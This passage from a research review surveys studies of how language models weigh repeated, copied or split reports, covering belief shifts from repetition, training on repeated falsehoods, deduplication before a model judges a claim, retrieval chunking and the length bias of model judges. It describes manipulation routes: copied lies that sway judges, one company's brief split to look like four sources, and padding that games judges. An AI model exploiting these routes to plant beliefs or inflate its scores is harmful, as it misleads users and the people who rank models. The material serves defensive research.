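The result has not proved general. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four later models on the same 100 statements in a simulated social media feed. Each model read five feeds of four posts, and one post appeared in all five. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest and sentiment. The researchers included the last three measures to check whether repetition affects belief in particular or raises all ratings,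 which psychologists call mere exposure. The table shows how much higher the repeated statements scored than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

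Only Gemma-3-4B showed a sizeable effect of repetition that was strongest for truth ratings. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements higher on every measure, with the largest increase for importance. Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings hardly changed. GPT-5-nano's did not change at all, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

Bouleimen and colleagues think that training decisions explain these differences better than a model's size or family does. GPT-5-nano behaves quite differently from the GPT-3 version that Griffin and colleagues tested, though both come from OpenAI. The other posts a model had seen in its feed also explained about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the statement itself did. Repetition, the kind of rating and the choice of model together explained only 6.4%. A result from one set of posts may therefore not carry over to another.

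The study collected 336,000 ratings, but this number overstates the evidence. The researchers ran each set-up three times and got practically identical answers, even at settings meant to make the output more random, so the second and third runs added very little.

Both studies also compare statements the model has seen with statements it hasn't, which limits what they show about repetition. A post that asserts something is weak evidence for it, so a reader could reasonably raise a truth rating after seeing the post once. Without a condition in which the post appears once, we can't tell how much of Gemma's extra point comes from the four repeats. The comparison of one report with three copies is better evidence about the effect of repetition.

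### Repetition in training data

Copies can also reach a model through its training data. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on many restatements of 52 facts. They varied the share of restatements that were false, such as a claim that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the restatements were false, 27–33% when half were, and more than 55% when at least nine-tenths were. Individual answers tended to stay the same for a long time and then change abruptly. Raising the false share also reduced the number of true restatements, so the study measures the effect of the balance between true and false versions, not of the number of copies alone.

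Metales and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of repetition by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a simulated stream of news. The model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on only one copy of each claim, a difference within the margin of error. However, the training procedure replayed accepted claims, so the model could still train several times on a claim that entered once.

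### Removing copies before the model judges

A note about shared origin had no effect on two of the four judges, so Metales and colleagues changed what the judges read. A program compares each new report with earlier ones and groups near-copies into a chain. The judge sees only the earliest report from each chain. In the simulated news stream, each false claim had one original report and ten verbatim copies, and the judge's verdict decided whether the small model would learn the claim. Each cell below gives the share of claims the judge accepted when it saw all the reports, then when it saw one per chain.

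| Judge | Copied lies accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% → 35% | 28% → 24% |
| phi4 | 57% → 33% | 51% → 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% → 65% | 85% → 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% → 47% | 69% → 67% |

The gain was smallest for Gemini Flash, which believes a single report anyway. Many lies still got through, partly because the simulation assumed the program had a 92% chance of recognising each copy, its measured success rate on lightly edited reprints. At that rate, it has only a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of catching all ten copies. In the other 57% of cases, the judge receives at least two reports that look separate.

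The researchers also inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran the detection programs on them. Acceptance of copied lies fell from 57% to 9% for phi4 and from 56% to 7% for Llama 3.2. These figures are too favourable, because the researchers had originally found the chains with the same kind of text comparison, so the programs were almost certain to detect them. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and about 10 for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 had been accepting some true claims, as well as false ones, because they were repeated.

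Comparing the wording of reports fails completely to catch rewrites by a language model, so Metales and colleagues built a second test. It measures what share of the names, dates, numbers and quotations in a later report are missing from the earlier one. If fewer than 40% are new, the program treats the later report as a copy. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. With the test, phi4's acceptance of reworded lies in real articles fell from 67% to 14%. When the rewriter also invented a few details, acceptance fell only to 34%.

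The test is much weaker on ordinary journalism. Reporters who work from a press release or an agency story usually add names and figures, and the test identified only 17% of such articles as sharing a source. It also can't help when two outlets agree on a lie and write it up separately, since neither has copied the other. phi4 accepted 62% of those lies when it was shown every report and 61% when it was shown one report per chain.

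Counting without a judge did even worse. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports accepted every copied lie in the simulated stream but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate chains accepted 57% of the copied lies and only half of the true claims, because the other half came from a single source.

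## Do models count passages or independent sources?

Most of what a search assistant reads falls somewhere between a reprint and a fully independent account. Two passages may come from the same web page, and four product reviews may draw on one company's press kit. Search systems also usually cut long pages into pieces before a model reads them, so the number of passages depends partly on the software.

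In September 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how cutting a text into separate records affects a model's judgment. They tested four small open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B) on 66 debated claims and 138 yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree. Each prompt contained evidence for both answers. They used the same 160 words in favour of one answer each time, but varied how many records the words were split into. They then measured the words' influence by the share of probability the model gave to that answer.

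Splitting 160 words from a single document into four records raised their influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. Merging 160 words from four separate sources into one record lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points. Lengthening one record from 40 to 160 words, all from the same document, raised influence by 3 to 30 points, and some increase was justified because the added words contained new information. In seven of the eight comparisons, splitting the 160-word record into four had a larger effect than lengthening the 40-word record to 160 words.

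This is only partly a failure of the models, because the prompts didn't show which records shared an origin. But it means that whoever builds the search system sets how much weight each page gets, perhaps without noticing. If the system splits a page into four passages, that page will tend to outweigh an equally good one that is left whole.

### Separating the words from the packaging

Each record has its own heading, number and separators, so using four records instead of one added 43 to 63 tokens to the prompt. A model might respond to this extra text rather than to the division of the words. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the six-slot prompts described earlier, in which two slots held the opposing answer and the 160 words filled either one or all of the other four. The table gives the effects on the 138 web questions, in percentage points.

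| Model | Dividing one source, original | Dividing one source, six slots | Merging four sources, original | Merging four sources, six slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +25.2 | +8.3 | −24.7 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +24.4 | +10.0 | −31.6 | −13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | +10.3 | +1.2 | −10.1 | −1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +25.2 | +3.2 | −26.7 | −1.5 |

Across both sets of questions, all sixteen effects kept the expected direction, but they shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, and four were too small to distinguish from zero. So dividing the words has an effect of its own, at least in the Qwen models, but most of the original effect came from the packaging. However, the control may be too strict, because it also removes any effect of counting labels, which is one way of counting passages. The empty slots kept labels showing which side they belonged to, so a model that counts labels would have found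 four in both versions.

Real publicity campaigns seldom reuse the same words, so Liu and colleagues created a more realistic case. They invented 48 pairs of competing products and wrote two kinds of evidence about them. The first kind consisted of four short texts in different genres, all restating one brief that contained three facts. The second consisted of four texts reporting separate findings from a laboratory, a user panel, an endurance test and service records. The table shows how much influence the texts gained when they filled four of the six slots instead of one.

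| Model | Four versions of one brief | Four independent findings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.5 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.7 | +5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | +27.4 | +15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 | +3.0 |

A reader judging by content would hardly react in either case, because the words are the same. Three of the models reacted more when the division made one company's brief look like four records than when it separated four real findings. Mistral-7B did the opposite. The order of the records also had a strong effect, which these averages don't show. For Qwen3-8B, separating the independent findings added 41 points with the records in one order and subtracted 50 with the order reversed, so the −4.3 in the table averages two large, opposite effects. It would be unwise to infer a general rule about how models count from these numbers.

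### Copies against different passages

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* that when retrieved passages conflicted, models of that period leaned towards the answer that appeared more often. Following the majority is sensible if the passages are independent, so a more telling test compares a majority made up of copies with a majority made up of different passages.

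Liu and colleagues made this comparison with real text. Each prompt began with two passages for one answer and one passage for the other. They then replaced the single passage with either four copies of it or four different passages for the same answer. The table shows how much more often the models chose that answer on the web questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Four copies | Four different passages |
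|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +31.9 | +40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | +34.1 | +42.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | +9.2 | +9.6 |
| Mistral-7B | +37.1 | +53.4 |

Over both sets of questions, the copies had 69% to 96% of the effect of the different passages. These small models respond mostly to the number of passages and somewhat to their content. Copying also moved the full written answers of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 by 16 to 21 points.

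In Naphade's experiment with paraphrases, ten versions of one page reversed more answers than ten different pages. The experiment used GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 disputed questions and 15,058 web passages. Two other models had rated about three-quarters of the passages as weak, meaning that they contained few citations and little expert testimony. This supports the suspicion that some of the different pages were poor, which would have given ten versions of a good page an unfair advantage. The results for Llama-3.1-70B also fit this explanation. Different pages changed its answers more often when the prompt contained only one or two documents, and the paraphrases overtook them only as more documents were added.

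Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained one passage on each side. The models then needed more evidence to change their answers, and for Llama-3.1-70B the effect of adding paraphrases diminished faster than the effect of adding different pages. In the smaller models, paraphrases were still more persuasive in some conditions. Naphade suggests that search systems should deliberately retrieve dissenting pages, which seems sound, though it would need testing on questions where one side is plainly wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step about the evidence produced an average shift of under half a percentage point. When asked which document mattered most, Llama-3.1-70B named the one whose removal would have changed its answer most on only 26% of questions.

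### A test with a known right answer

It is hard to say exactly how much any of these models over-counted, because nobody knows how much a real web page should change a reader's beliefs. Shao and colleagues (November 2026) avoided this problem by testing models in the invented setting for which they had calculated how much weight dependent reports should carry.

1. A program picks the true answer, yes or no, with a starting probability of yes of 25%, 50% or 75%.
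2. Two sources each form a view of the answer, independently of each other.
3. Each source issues three reports. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the correlation between reports from one source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1.
4. The model reads all six reports, the source of each one and all the probabilities behind them, and replies with its own probability of yes.

The exact answer comes from adding up the ways in which the reports could have arisen. At a correlation of 0.3, where a source is right 74.9% of the time and each report misstates its view 19.9% of the time, the chance that a source says yes three times when the truth is yes is

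0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

The first term covers the case where the source is correct and all three reports are faithful, and the second covers the case where the source is mistaken and all three reports misstate its view. If the truth is no, the same calculation gives 0.135. The likelihood ratio is 2.87, so the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones.

Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact probability in 2,974 of the 2,976 cases (744 at each correlation), and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 2,975. In a further test, the researchers replaced one report with a new report, an exact copy or a paraphrase. Both models changed their answers by the correct amount for the new report and treated the copy and the paraphrase almost identically. So some current models can count sources correctly, even when reports are neither copies nor fully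 independent.

Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every correlation. It treated three agreeing reports as worth 3.9 independent ones when the correct value was 3, 2.6 when it was 1.7, and 2.2 when it was 1.27. When the reports were fully dependent, and so worth only 1, it treated them as worth 2.9. If both sources say yes three times, the reports are fully dependent and the starting odds are even, the correct probability is 78%, but a weight of 2.9 gives 97%. Two open-weight models made the same error in a slightly different version of the test, where Qwen2.5-32B gave a weight of 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B gave 5.5.

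GPT-6 Luna had the opposite problem, giving too little weight to evidence of every kind. Its most common reply was the starting probability, which it gave in 1,578 of 2,972 valid answers, although that reply is right only when the reports cancel out. A test with copies alone might have missed this problem.

The gap between these models may be partly due to their settings. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, at low effort, while the researchers had switched reasoning off for Haiku and Luna. Haiku could still write out some working in its reply, and its accuracy seems to have depended on this. When the researchers told it not to show reasoning in a later run, its average reply shrank from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The comparison therefore shows only that the small models failed at this calculation when their reasoning was limited,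 not that small models are incapable of it.

### The instruction to count each source once

To prevent double counting, Shao and colleagues added a sentence that told the model, for each source, to "use only its earliest original report and count it once". As the earlier comparison of counting rules showed, this rule gives the correct probability when the reports are copies but discards evidence when they are independent. If six independent reports all say yes and the starting odds are even, the correct probability is 97.6%, but a model that follows the instruction will answer 77.5%. The rule also keeps the wrong report whenever a source's first report disagrees with its other two.

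The table shows how the instruction changed each model's error, measured as the average squared distance from the exact probability. A positive number is an improvement.

| Correlation | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0440 | −0.0295 | +0.0140 |
| 0.3 | −0.0230 | −0.0066 | no clear change |
| 0.6 | −0.0123 | +0.0095 | no clear change |
| 1 | 0 | +0.0302 | no clear change |

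The instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate because their answers were already right and they followed it exactly in every case. At a correlation of 0, even an ideal reader has an average squared error of 0.133 against the truth, because the reports are unreliable, and the instruction added a third to that.

Haiku also followed the instruction most of the time. This reduced its error when the reports were strongly correlated, because Haiku had been over-counting badly and the rule was nearly right. When the reports were independent, its error rose, because the rule was less accurate than Haiku's own answers had been. Luna rarely followed the instruction. At a correlation of 0, it gave the prescribed answer in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the prescribed answer was the starting probability. Luna still improved, because the instruction moved some of its other answers in the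 right direction. Whether a model follows the instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction helps.

The result also varied between the two open-weight models. Qwen2.5-32B improved at every correlation level, by up to 0.078. Gemma-3-27B got 0.026 worse when the reports were independent and 0.043 better when they were fully dependent.

Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, telling models that copies and rewordings add nothing, that different reports from one source may still add something, and that they should avoid counting these too much or too little. The note did almost no harm, raising error by at most 0.0002 in any of the four main models. But at full correlation it reduced error by only 0.0027 for Haiku, the model that most needed help, compared with 0.0302 for the blunt instruction. Judging by the errors given earlier, counting each source's majority view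 once would probably work better, but Shao and colleagues did not try it on a model. They advise running a model with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, and keeping the instruction only if it lowers the squared error of the model's probabilities.

### When the model has to guess how reports are related

These prompts gave the models a lot of information. In an exploratory follow-up on 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues withheld how often a source is right and how often its reports misstate its view, and described the correlation only in words, as one of four levels. The new prompts still gave the starting probability and the reliability of a single report. With the full figures, Opus and Sol had both matched the exact probability in all 998 cases. Without them, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435.

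Part of that fall is unavoidable, because the exact probability depends on numbers the models no longer had, so a sensible estimate will often miss it. Both models still gave agreeing reports less weight as the correlation rose, rather than simply counting them. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus weighted three agreeing reports as 1.86 independent ones, while the correct value was 1.70. The result is better evidence of how much precise weighting depends on precise information than of any fault in the models.

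Telling a model only which source each passage comes from has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues labelled the four copies in their prompts and added a rule that passages from the same source count once. The rule reduced Mistral-7B's tendency to choose the copied side by about 10 points, did little for Phi-4-mini, and did not help Qwen3-8B. A further test suggests that Qwen3-8B had trouble counting origins and more trouble using the count to answer a factual question. Given a diagram that linked each record to its origin, it correctly judged whether two records shared an origin 59% of the time, and it picked the answer with more separate origins only 51% of the time. When a program counted the origins and gave the model only the result, two against one, the model chose correctly every time. Its accuracy fell to 54% when the same result appeared next to the original factual question.

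Larger models can misuse such information by discounting reports too heavily. With the one-source note used by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 79% of false claims after three copies but only 20% after ten. If the note had made it count the copies once, it would have accepted about 93% in both cases, as it did after a single report. *Copies or Sources?*, an October 2026 study by Gao, Li and colleagues, compares models' answers with exact probabilities when some of the reports are restatements. Shao and colleagues report that the study found statements about sources could also weaken the effect of documents that really were distinct, by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale. This is a small drop of 1 to 3 percentage points from even odds.

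In medicine, for example, several papers often report the same clinical trial. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, asked GPT-5.5 in one conversation which of two reports came from a trial already included in the evidence, and in a separate conversation to combine the reports. The model could recognise a second report from the same trial and still count it as independent support.

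### When extra documents help for another reason

Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found that adding copies and paraphrases of a document has almost no effect on accuracy, which seems to contradict much of the above. They asked four models 1,900 short questions about invented events, so the answers had to come from the documents in the prompt. Each prompt contained up to five documents, all supporting the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

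| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five different documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

Nothing in the prompts contradicted the answer, and the model only had to find it. The gain from different documents is therefore not evidence that the model gives independent sources proper weight.

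Genre seems to explain much of the gain. The documents came in five genres, and models that read a single encyclopaedia article answered 70% to 85% of questions correctly, against 37% to 62% for a single social media post. Every set of five different documents included an encyclopaedia article, while the single documents in the first column were drawn from all five genres. On a somewhat different set of questions, one encyclopaedia article brought Llama-3.1-8B to 84.6%, close to its result for five different documents, and Gemma-3-12B to 82.4%, above its result for five.

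Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of genres itself. They removed every document that contained the answer's own words or a near match, which left 252 questions. Llama-3.1-8B still rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five different ones, but only to 42.9% with five copies. This shows that the gain doesn't depend on finding the exact phrase. It could still arise because some genres state a fact more clearly than others, since copying an unclear post five times doesn't make it clearer.

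### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because their tasks differ, as the results for Llama 3.2 show. In the fact-checking experiment by Metales and colleagues, three copies of a report made the model far more likely to accept a false claim. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter version was 68.5% correct with three copies of a document and 69.6% correct with one. Metales and colleagues had the model decide whether to believe a claim, and repetition can tip that decision. Ross and colleagues had it report what a document says, and a model that fails to find the answer in the first copy will probably fail in the third.

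The choice of model matters as much. When Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 read the same six reports with the same figures, one was nearly exact and the other almost tripled the weight of dependent reports. Most of the studies that found heavy over-counting tested models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so their results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The good results for strong models come mainly from prompts that disclosed everything. The most useful missing test would be to run the natural-text experiments of Liu and colleagues on Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which nobody has done yet.

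### Grouping passages before the model reads them

If a model can't reliably group passages by source, other software might be able to. Liu and colleagues propose removing copies within each group, keeping whatever the remaining passages add, and passing the result to the model as one record. Keeping only the earliest report would lose that added content. But the passages must first be grouped correctly. On the invented product campaigns, two programs that compare wording failed to identify any of the 96 sets of texts that shared a brief. A program that compares the meaning of sentences identified all of them and kept the independent findings separate. The researchers had written the texts from templates, so this result may not hold for ordinary prose.

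How passages should be grouped into sources can also depend on the question. Two articles might quote the same unemployment figure but include separate interviews with employers. They count as one source on the unemployment rate but two on employers' views. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this question-dependent grouping to teams of AI agents that share a store of notes. In such a store, agents can summarise a mistaken note repeatedly until the summaries form a false majority, and the resulting wrong conclusion then goes back into the store as a new note.

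Lin and colleagues' system estimates, for each question, which notes rest on the same underlying evidence. It averages the support within each group, so a source doesn't gain weight when many notes derive from it. If too few independent groups remain, the system searches for more evidence or traces a note back to the one it came from. Tracing works only if the agents recorded where their notes came from. Lin and colleagues report that the system beat existing methods on several benchmarks.

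### Training models to use the origin of a report

Another approach is to train the model itself, as Huang, Liu and colleagues did with Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (October 2026). Their prompts describe a yes-or-no question, each source's record of right and wrong measurements, and a series of reports. The prompts label each report as either a new observation or a relay, which passes on an earlier one.

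The researchers wrote 4,000 groups of matched prompts and trained the models on how the answers to the prompts in a group should relate. Adding a relay should leave the log-odds unchanged. Adding a new observation should change them by the amount Bayes' rule requires, however many relays came before it. The order of the reports should make no difference. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models on the same groups, using only the correct probability for each prompt. The table gives the results, with the comparison training first.

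| Measure | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in log-odds after eight relays (correct value 0) | 1.01 → 0.09 | 1.11 → 0.12 |
| Typical error in the response to new evidence, in log-odds | 0.68 → 0.40 | 0.75 → 0.41 |
| Distinction between a relay and a new observation (correct value 1) | 0.03 → 0.78 | 0.07 → 0.77 |

A shift of 1.01 raises a probability of 50% to 73% without any new evidence, so ordinary training on correct answers had left a serious problem. The last row is the most important because a model could resist relays by ignoring everything that arrives late, much as Luna stayed near the starting probability. The researchers compared pairs of prompts in which the same author reported the same result, once as a relay and once as a new observation. After the comparison training, the models responded almost identically to the two. After the new training, the difference between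 their responses was more than three-quarters of the correct size. Schuster and colleagues, who had earlier trained a model to disregard repeated tables, did not run such a test.

The improvement held for longer chains of relays and for unfamiliar subjects, but the fit to the correct probabilities got somewhat worse when the starting probabilities and track records were outside the training range. The new method also used thirteen prompts from each group while the comparison used seven, so some of its advantage may come from the additional material. Every prompt correctly labeled the relays. A model with this training would still need someone to supply those labels, and a dishonest publisher could label a relay as a new observation.

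## Do longer arguments win with model judges?

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, lengthening a record from 40 to 160 words made it more influential, but the added words also contained new information. Research on model judges has the same ambiguity. A typical judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and train new ones, so a judge biased toward length rewards models for writing too much.

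Model judges tend to prefer longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models judge pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 to 14 words longer on average. For medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) associates a doubling of length with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings, and up to 3 places for longer conversations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that a GPT-4-Turbo judge also favoured longer arguments in debates.

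### The objection from information

None of these correlations shows that length itself affects a judge's choice. A longer summary may include a finding that a shorter one leaves out, and a longer medical answer may mention a side effect. The medical study controls for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position, but not for the answer's content. When Zarei and colleagues limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57% of decided pairs, down from 74%. But the limit restricts what a summary can cover as well as how long it is, so either could explain the drop.

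*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality that a judge sees into two parts. *Information mass* is how much information an answer contains, and it usually grows with length. *Desirability* covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare its normal answers with altered versions. Detailed answers beat normal ones, and normal answers beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times lost to the original more often than it won, and answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. The paper concludes that length helps mainly because longer answers contain more information.

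The pasting test is good evidence that this judge did not simply reward length, but the theory built on it is less secure. Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the judge will accept an answer, which resembles Petty and Cacioppo's definition of a strong argument as one that persuades. Hu and colleagues also measure information by conditional entropy, which does not depend on whether the information is true.

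A judge that prefers more informative answers can be misled when those answers are untrue. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests judges that compare answers about images. On a benchmark where the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly better than guessing.

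Extra information does not always explain why model judges prefer longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyses length and unique content as separate predictors of judges' choices. Longer answers won more often with Llama, Gemma and Qwen judges, by 9.1, 11.2 and 5.9 percentage points respectively, but only Qwen significantly preferred unique content. A fourth judge, Skywork, which was trained specifically to score answers, showed no significant preference for length.

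The table lists the main ways of measuring length bias and how well each one meets the objection.

| Design | Could information explain a preference for the longer answer? |
|---|---|
| Correlate length with verdicts | Yes |
| Add length to a regression | Yes, unless the regression also measures information |
| Compare answers that people rated as equal | Yes, if people missed a real difference |
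| Pad an answer by rewording it at greater length | Only if the rewording added content |
| Repeat part of an answer | No |
| Pad some answers and cut others | Only if the padding added content; the cut answers show whether the judge notices missing content |

### People as the standard

People may prefer longer answers too, and a judge that stands in for them could reproduce this preference without exaggerating it. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, tested whether model judges favor longer answers more than people do. They first had GPT-4 compare answers that a single model had written for three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. When the lengths differed greatly, GPT-4 nearly always chose the longer answer, but the longer answers might have been better.

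Saito and colleagues then used pairs of conversations that people had already compared. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they had chosen the longer conversation, and much less when they had chosen the shorter one. The researchers turned this gap into a bias score, where 0 means no gap. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

Later judges vary more in how much they favour length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them about 2 points less than people did. When people rated two answers as equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that models judging recorded speech also favoured longer answers, but this hardly changed their ranking of the systems because it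 mainly affected close pairs.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of measure and data. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 judges had a verbosity bias below 0.011 on the benchmark MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini, one of the most biased judges in *PRIMEAPE*, had the highest value, 0.010. The study used one set of judging instructions and one formula for length differences, and it warns against generalising from them.

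### Adding words without adding content

Padding tests don't need human verdicts, because the experimenter knows that the longer answer contains nothing new. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used 23 answers with numbered lists. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the new list was placed before the old one, so that the answer made every point twice. A judge failed if it rated this version above the original. Saito and colleagues report that GPT-4 failed less than 10% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 failed more than 90%. The judges always called two identical answers a tie, so the failures were not random choices between equal texts.

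*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether padding an answer sways model judges, as part of CALM, a suite of tests for twelve biases. For each of 500 maths and science questions, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers, one clearer than the other, and then padded the less clear one. Each judge compared the original pair twice and the padded pair once. The *consistency rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge repeats the original comparison, and the *robustness rate* is the share that stay the same after padding. Subtracting the robustness rate from the consistency rate gives the effect of padding beyond chance.

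| Judge | Consistency rate | Robustness to padding | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 99.8% | 90.0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.0% | 91.5% | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 97.7% | 2.1 |
| GLM-4 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.9% | 95.2% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 99.4% | 88.4% | 11.0 |

These effects are small, but CALM pads only the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding will keep choosing the better answer and look robust. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) therefore padded the better answer as well. It tested five judges from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. When the better answer was the padded one, all five changed more than 5% of their verdicts beyond chance. They penalized padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favored it.

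The judges were instructed to ignore length, so this counts as a bias in the study. It is partly defensible, though, because padding makes an answer less clear, and the original two answers differed mainly in clarity. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) raises the same problem with all rewording tests, which may change an answer's fluency or style along with its length.

Lengthening answers mechanically avoids part of this problem. *BabelJudge* (2026) repeats sentences already in an answer, appending them to the end, so the longer version is strictly worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) adds the same harmless, generic text to every answer. The bias score it reports is 0.547 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

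### Five judges and nine ways of asking

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested model judges on both padded and truncated answers. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that was meant to add no facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. A model that judges only content should prefer the complete answers to the truncated ones but show no preference for the expanded answers over the short ones.

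The length scores in the table are the share of the 50 pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The plain prompt asks for a verdict with reasons, and the step-by-step prompt asks for a careful analysis first. The combined method also asks for scores on five criteria and presents each pair twice, once in each order.

| Judge | Length score, plain prompt | Step by step | Combined method | Complete answer chosen over cut one, plain prompt |
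|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, three judges preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. Claude's lean was a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. All five judges nearly always recognised the complete answer, so they respond to content, although an answer that stops early is easy to spot.

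In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the supposed expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the original counted as the longer text. The scores therefore mix a preference for padding with a preference for longer originals.

Soumik compared nine strategies, counting the plain prompt, and found none that reduced the length preference in every judge. The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. It also moved both judges towards longer answers, so better agreement with people doesn't show that a judge has lost its length bias. The method's criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning, which may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the shift because the step-by-step prompt had nearly the same effect on GPT-4o.

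Formatting had a larger effect than length in this study. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Long answers often have more formatting, so in ordinary comparisons a preference for formatting could be mistaken for a preference for length, or the reverse. The experiments date from April to June 2025, so the judges are an older generation than the five that punished padding in the study by Lukassen and colleagues.

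### Correcting a leaderboard for length

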